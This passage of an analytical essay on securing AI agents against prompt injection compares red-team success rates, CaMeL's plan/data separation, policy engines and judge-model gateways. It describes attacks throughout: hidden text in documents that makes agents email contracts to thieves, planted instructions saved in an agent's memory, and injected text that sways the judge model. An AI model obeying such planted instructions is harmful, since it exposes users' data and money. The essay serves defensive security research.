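| Fable 5.1 | Existing | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Stronger | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Existing | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Stronger | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

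Without probes, the rate for Opus 5 rose from under 3 percent to over 90 percent on the same scenarios. Anthropic considers this test highly permissive because real attackers usually cannot practice on the exact system they target, and because repeated attempts make detection more likely.

The results for Fable 5.1 also include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which responds in its place when a safety classifier detects a possible cybersecurity risk. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The weakness was in the combined system, which is the one customers use.

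Anthropic's browser tests gave a better result. With the company's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios, compared with 2.64 percent of attempts without them. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.7 percent of scenarios, at 95 percent confidence. Moreover, testers had developed the attacks against an older model.

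For its April card on GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, according to VentureBeat. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says that in October OpenAI reported a robustness score of 97.13 percent for GPT-6 Sol against instructions hidden in outside content. If the remaining 2.87 percent were each attempt's chance of success, and attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 attempts.

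Researchers also keep finding attacks on working products. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

### Whether the second layer is worth having

One reply to Díaz and colleagues is that models have improved since May 2025. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted by Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully." In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface. By September, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in a test of that kind. These results are strong evidence that the defenses reduce risk, but they do not guarantee security. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

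Many tasks may not need a guarantee. If an attack makes an agent file an email in the wrong folder, the user can move it back, and a small risk of that may be preferable to approving every action. Díaz and colleagues' conclusion allows for this. Designers still need to be careful about what they treat as reversible, because users can only undo what they notice. An agent may also save a planted instruction in its memory, where it can affect later tasks unrelated to the original email.

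Models can also use context that fixed rules miss. Díaz and colleagues consider this the main strength of the second layer, since a model can detect subtler or changing attack patterns. It matters most for harms the rules don't prevent, such as distorted summaries in CaMeL. If the quarantined model did not follow the planted instruction, it would not distort the summary.

In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, Simon Willison (2025) welcomes the policy engine but has trouble seeing how the second layer, which offers no guarantees, is "a worthwhile addition to the security strategy." He also questions Google's proposal to adjust an agent's permissions to each task, because the only method he can think of would use more AI, which an injection might also influence.

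The Shade results support both positions. Against the stronger attacker, probes reduced successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once fell only from 38 to 36. The probes could prevent most thefts at a company that faces many casual attackers, but they offer little protection against a persistent attacker who needs to succeed only once.

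If a second-layer classifier can only add restrictions to those of the policy engine, an attacker who fools it still faces every fixed rule. The proposal to apply stricter rules when a model predicts trouble works this way. But if the classifier can remove a restriction, for example by letting a payment go through without the user's approval, an attacker who fools it also gets past that rule.

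## What guarantees cost in usefulness

A fixed rule does not depend on a model's judgment, but it can stop an agent from doing what its user wants. Díaz and colleagues concede that traditional restrictions lack awareness of context and "can overly restrict utility." Utility here means the share of legitimate tasks an agent still completes with a defense in place.

Their case of an agent that sends an email after reading a document shows why. Suppose one user asks the agent to summarize a contract and send the summary to an accountant. Another asks only for a summary, but hidden text in the contract makes the agent email it to a thief. The policy engine receives the same two requests in both cases, first to read and then to send. A rule against sending email after reading a document would block the accountant's summary along with the theft, and without the rule both emails would go out.

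A list of approved recipients would help, but the accountant might not be on it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) adds that this kind of control can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved destination but not from telling an approved one too much. It argues for combining fixed enforcement with rules about context. CaMeL's labels work better here because they record whether the recipient's address came from the user or from the contract. They help less if the user asks the agent to write to the accountant named in the contract, because the correct address then also comes from an untrusted document.

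### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

CaMeL plans before it reads any email, so it cannot plan a task whose steps are in an email. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The manager may want a meeting moved or a file deleted. An ordinary agent reads the email and decides what to do, but this also lets an attacker gain control of it through an email. The user could read the email and pass on each instruction, but the agent would then save much less work.

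Agents that operate a computer through its screen face this problem at almost every step, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each click. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write branches in advance for the situations it predicts, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. Quarantined models describe the screen and check whether a predicted condition holds, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for CaMeL's plans for simpler tasks, which use tools such as email and calendars.

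The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. It retained up to 57 percent of the undefended performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure counts a task as completed if any of five plans succeeds, so matching it in practice would require someone to pick out the plan that works. With a single plan, the design retained 28 percent. The undefended agent was also at a disadvantage because the researchers limited it to 15 steps per task to save time and money. It scored 37.7 percent, compared with a published 58.1 percent with 50 steps.

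Foerster and colleagues nevertheless expect the loss of usefulness to shrink as planners improve. On one set of 60 tasks, the choice of planner made a large difference to the five-plan score, while changing the model that operated the screen moved it by only about three percentage points. Tasks that truly depend on untrusted text will remain difficult, but the team found that some tasks only appear to depend on it and can be planned if the plan includes enough checks.

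### CaMeL's scores and running costs

Most independent figures for CaMeL come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, with or without planted instructions in the material they read. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that, without an attack, GPT-4o completed 83.0 percent of tasks with no defense and 53.6 percent with CaMeL. They measured the first figure but took the second from CaMeL's developers because they could not fully reproduce the developers' results.

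The gap disappears when the benchmark includes attacks. The undefended agent then completed 50.0 percent of its tasks and CaMeL completed 54.5 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. CaMeL therefore reduces task completion mainly for users who are not being attacked.

Other accounts give different scores. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a new run without attacks in which CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks (30 percent), compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The run required adapting CaMeL's released code to the test, which may have affected the result. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives 67 percent, but cites an unrelated paper on poisoned training data for that figure. These numbers are too far apart to support one estimate of the loss.

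Results with newer models also vary. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. When each agent ran CaMeL, the success rate fell from 87.5 to 82.1 percent with GPT-5.5 and from 88.4 to 67.0 percent with Claude Fable 5. They found that the loss tends to shrink as models become more capable, but Fable 5 is a large exception. Like Foerster and colleagues, they ran CaMeL without security policies, so the losses in both studies come from separating the plan from the data. A policy that blocked legitimate actions would increase those losses.

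CaMeL also needs more computation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that it uses 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and providers usually charge by the token. The computer-use version needed 1.88 times as many tokens. Fides, a related system that consults the planner again at every step, needed 29.6 times as many in the same study.

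Developers can recover some of the lost usefulness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* suggests storing plans for common requests and using ordinary software instead of a model to read structured data, and reports that together these cut token use and delay by up to half in internal tests. Nikolaou and colleagues save computation by checking a plan before it runs. For example, if a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, their software can immediately reject a plan that lacks an approval step, whereas CaMeL would detect the problem only after a long investigation. However, their method simplifies loops in a way that can make a safe plan look unsafe.

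### Who writes the policies and who approves the actions

Someone also has to decide what the agent may do. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive policies for a large range of actions are "complex and difficult to scale." In CaMeL, each tool has its own policy function, and a large company may have hundreds of tools. Krti Tallam and Emma Miller of SentinelAI predict in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that the rules will be duplicated and inconsistent, and that nobody will review them as a whole. Willison still hasn't fully worked out Amazon's cloud permissions system after two decades in application security, and he worries more about any design that makes ordinary users think about policies.

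The security specialist Adam Shostack reviews Google's paper mostly favorably in *Google's approach to AI Agents*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He does not dispute the trade-off between utility and security, but he wants Google to state more clearly which duties belong to its customers. He also finds the paper's use of "alignment" to mean that an agent's actions match the user's intent confusing. If the travel company Expedia uses Google's Gemini to buy someone a ticket, he asks, whose interests should the agent serve? Anyone who writes a policy for that agent has to answer that question, because the company and the traveler may want different limits.

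When a rule cannot settle a case, the system can ask the user. Díaz and colleagues recommend this for critical or irreversible actions, such as large payments and changes to security settings. But every request interrupts the user, and people who see too many start approving them without reading them. CaMeL's developers concede this problem in a passage that Willison quotes. Willison adds that even experts have lapses, citing Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. A guarantee that the system will ask before sending money does not protect users who approve every request.

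Tallam and Miller propose sorting actions by risk so that users see fewer approval requests. An agent could read a calendar after a basic check of where its data came from. Moving a file to a shared folder would need a quick confirmation if untrusted data had influenced the action. Sending email or money would need CaMeL's full checks and approval through more than one factor, such as a password and a phone. They cite tests in which similar schemes for cloud systems preserved more than 90 percent of legitimate work, but those tests did not involve CaMeL. An email assistant would benefit less, since much of its useful work is sending email.

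### How much freedom to leave the agent

The 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* proposes a stricter rule, under which an agent that has read untrusted input must be constrained so that the input cannot trigger any consequential action. This would protect the contract in the earlier example, but it would also rule out an assistant that reads a manager's email and carries out whatever requests it contains.

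Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose each step, but place a second model between the agent and its tools. This model rewrites every tool result to remove suspected instructions. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed 74.1 percent of tasks with this filter, about 20 points more than with CaMeL, and none of the test attacks succeeded. This is weak evidence of security, however, and the researchers warn that the benchmark's attacks are weak. On another benchmark, attacks succeeded 16 percent of the time, although the researchers attribute these cases to harmless actions that the benchmark counted as attacks.

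A rough calculation shows when CaMeL's loss of utility is worth accepting. Let *q* be the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack and *s* the chance that the attack succeeds without the defense. Let *d* be the drop in the completion rate when there is no attack, and let *L* be the harm from a successful attack, measured in the number of completed tasks that would make up for it. A defense that stops every attack is worth its cost in lost tasks when

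*q s L > (1 − q) d*

In the figures from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, *d* is 0.294 and *s* is 0.577. If one task in 100 contains an attack, the defense is worthwhile when a successful attack does more harm than the loss of about 50 completed tasks. If a better model reduces *s* to 0.01 and *d* stays the same, the threshold rises to about 2,900 tasks. The theft of a company's customer records might justify the defense at either threshold, but a misfiled email would not. The calculation leaves out computation, policy writing and approvals, all of which raise the threshold.

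### Fixed checks on refunds

Fixed rules reduce an agent's usefulness least when software can calculate the limits of a legitimate action. The refund agent that Saboo and Dong demonstrated in August 2026 is an example, because a refund should never exceed what the customer paid. A rule can enforce that limit without information about the customer's motives. A dishonest customer could still obtain a refund up to the limit, however, because the rule cannot verify that the goods arrived damaged.

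The rule also has to express the limit correctly, because a check can run reliably on every action and still enforce the wrong limit. The published sample code, which is only a demonstration, handles one $149 order and blocks any change to the orders table unless the database command contains the characters "149.00". It would reject a refund of $134.10, even though the agent's normal work includes deducting restocking fees. It would accept a refund of $10,149.00, which contains the same characters. A production system could avoid both errors by looking up the order and comparing its amount with the refund as numbers.

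### Letting a model write or apply the policy

For many tasks, a developer cannot calculate a limit in advance. Tsai and Bagdasarian propose that a language model write a new policy for each request. The model receives the request and information the developer trusts, such as the user's address book and folder names, but never the contents of emails. Ordinary software then checks every proposed action against the policy. In one example, a user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The resulting policy forbids the agent to delete anything and lets it send only messages that come from that user, go to work addresses, and have "urgent" in the subject line.

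In a small test with 20 tasks, the agent completed an average of 12.0 under the generated policies and 14.0 with no policy. It completed none under a fixed policy that prohibited all changes. It completed an average of 12.2 under a fixed policy that prohibited only deletion, but that policy did not stop it from forwarding email in response to instructions in a planted message. The generated policies blocked the forwarding, except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, which let whoever wrote those emails decide what the agent should do.

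An attacker's email cannot change such a policy if the information the developer trusts is trustworthy, but the policy may still be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the design assumes the model writing the policy is safe, which undermines its guarantees. It also points out that a compromised planner could look for harmful actions that the policy happens to allow.

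Google Cloud's product gives the model a larger role. UMass Amherst describes it as an adoption of Tsai and Bagdasarian's design, but its enforcement works differently. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, administrators write rules in plain English, and nothing translates them into a policy language that ordinary software could enforce. A language model judges each proposed action as the agent works, using the rules, the user's request and the conversation so far. A gateway removes any action the model rejects.

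This gives the system some of the context that fixed rules lack. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, relays Google's example of a finance team's agent. Before the earnings announcement, a rule allows quarterly results to go only to company addresses. The system lets the agent email the results to the company's controller but not to an outside investor. When hidden text in a planning document tells the agent to delete draft forecasts, the system blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

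The remaining guarantee is narrow. If an administrator has set up the gateway correctly, it sends the agent's proposed actions to a judge model and removes the ones the judge rejects. The judge's decisions are not guaranteed to be right. Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, whom Pogorelec quotes, warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a probabilistic model, and recommends using other controls as well. The system also does not check streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece. If the conversation includes text from a malicious document, an attacker may be able to influence the judge as well as the agent.

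A wrong approval does not give the agent new powers, because the product works alongside ordinary access controls and cannot override them. Administrators can still weaken protection by using the product for rules that software could enforce exactly, such as the ban on automatic refunds above $75 that Google Cloud gives as an example.

### Whether agents can share policies

Google's work on safe types served hundreds of applications. Agents can similarly share enforcement machinery. A company can run one Google Cloud gateway and policy engine for agents in many projects, and experts can examine a single CaMeL interpreter for everyone who uses it.

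Some rules can be shared too. Tallam and Miller suggest reusable modules, such as a rule that lets files go only to people within the organization. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* proposes a more general vocabulary based on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Each rule specifies the roles of the sender and recipient, whom the information is about, the type of information and the conditions for passing it on. Many hospitals could share a rule that lets a patient's test results go to the doctor treating that patient.

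Each hospital would still have to tell the system who is treating whom. Safe types avoid most of this work because the compiler can check that a piece of a query appears in the source code. But an agent's policy often depends on facts that change outside the software. Google's finance rule works only if the system has the date of the earnings announcement, and Sehrawat advises administrators to put such facts in the agent's instructions. If the company postpones the announcement and nobody updates the date, the agent may be allowed to send the results to investors too early.
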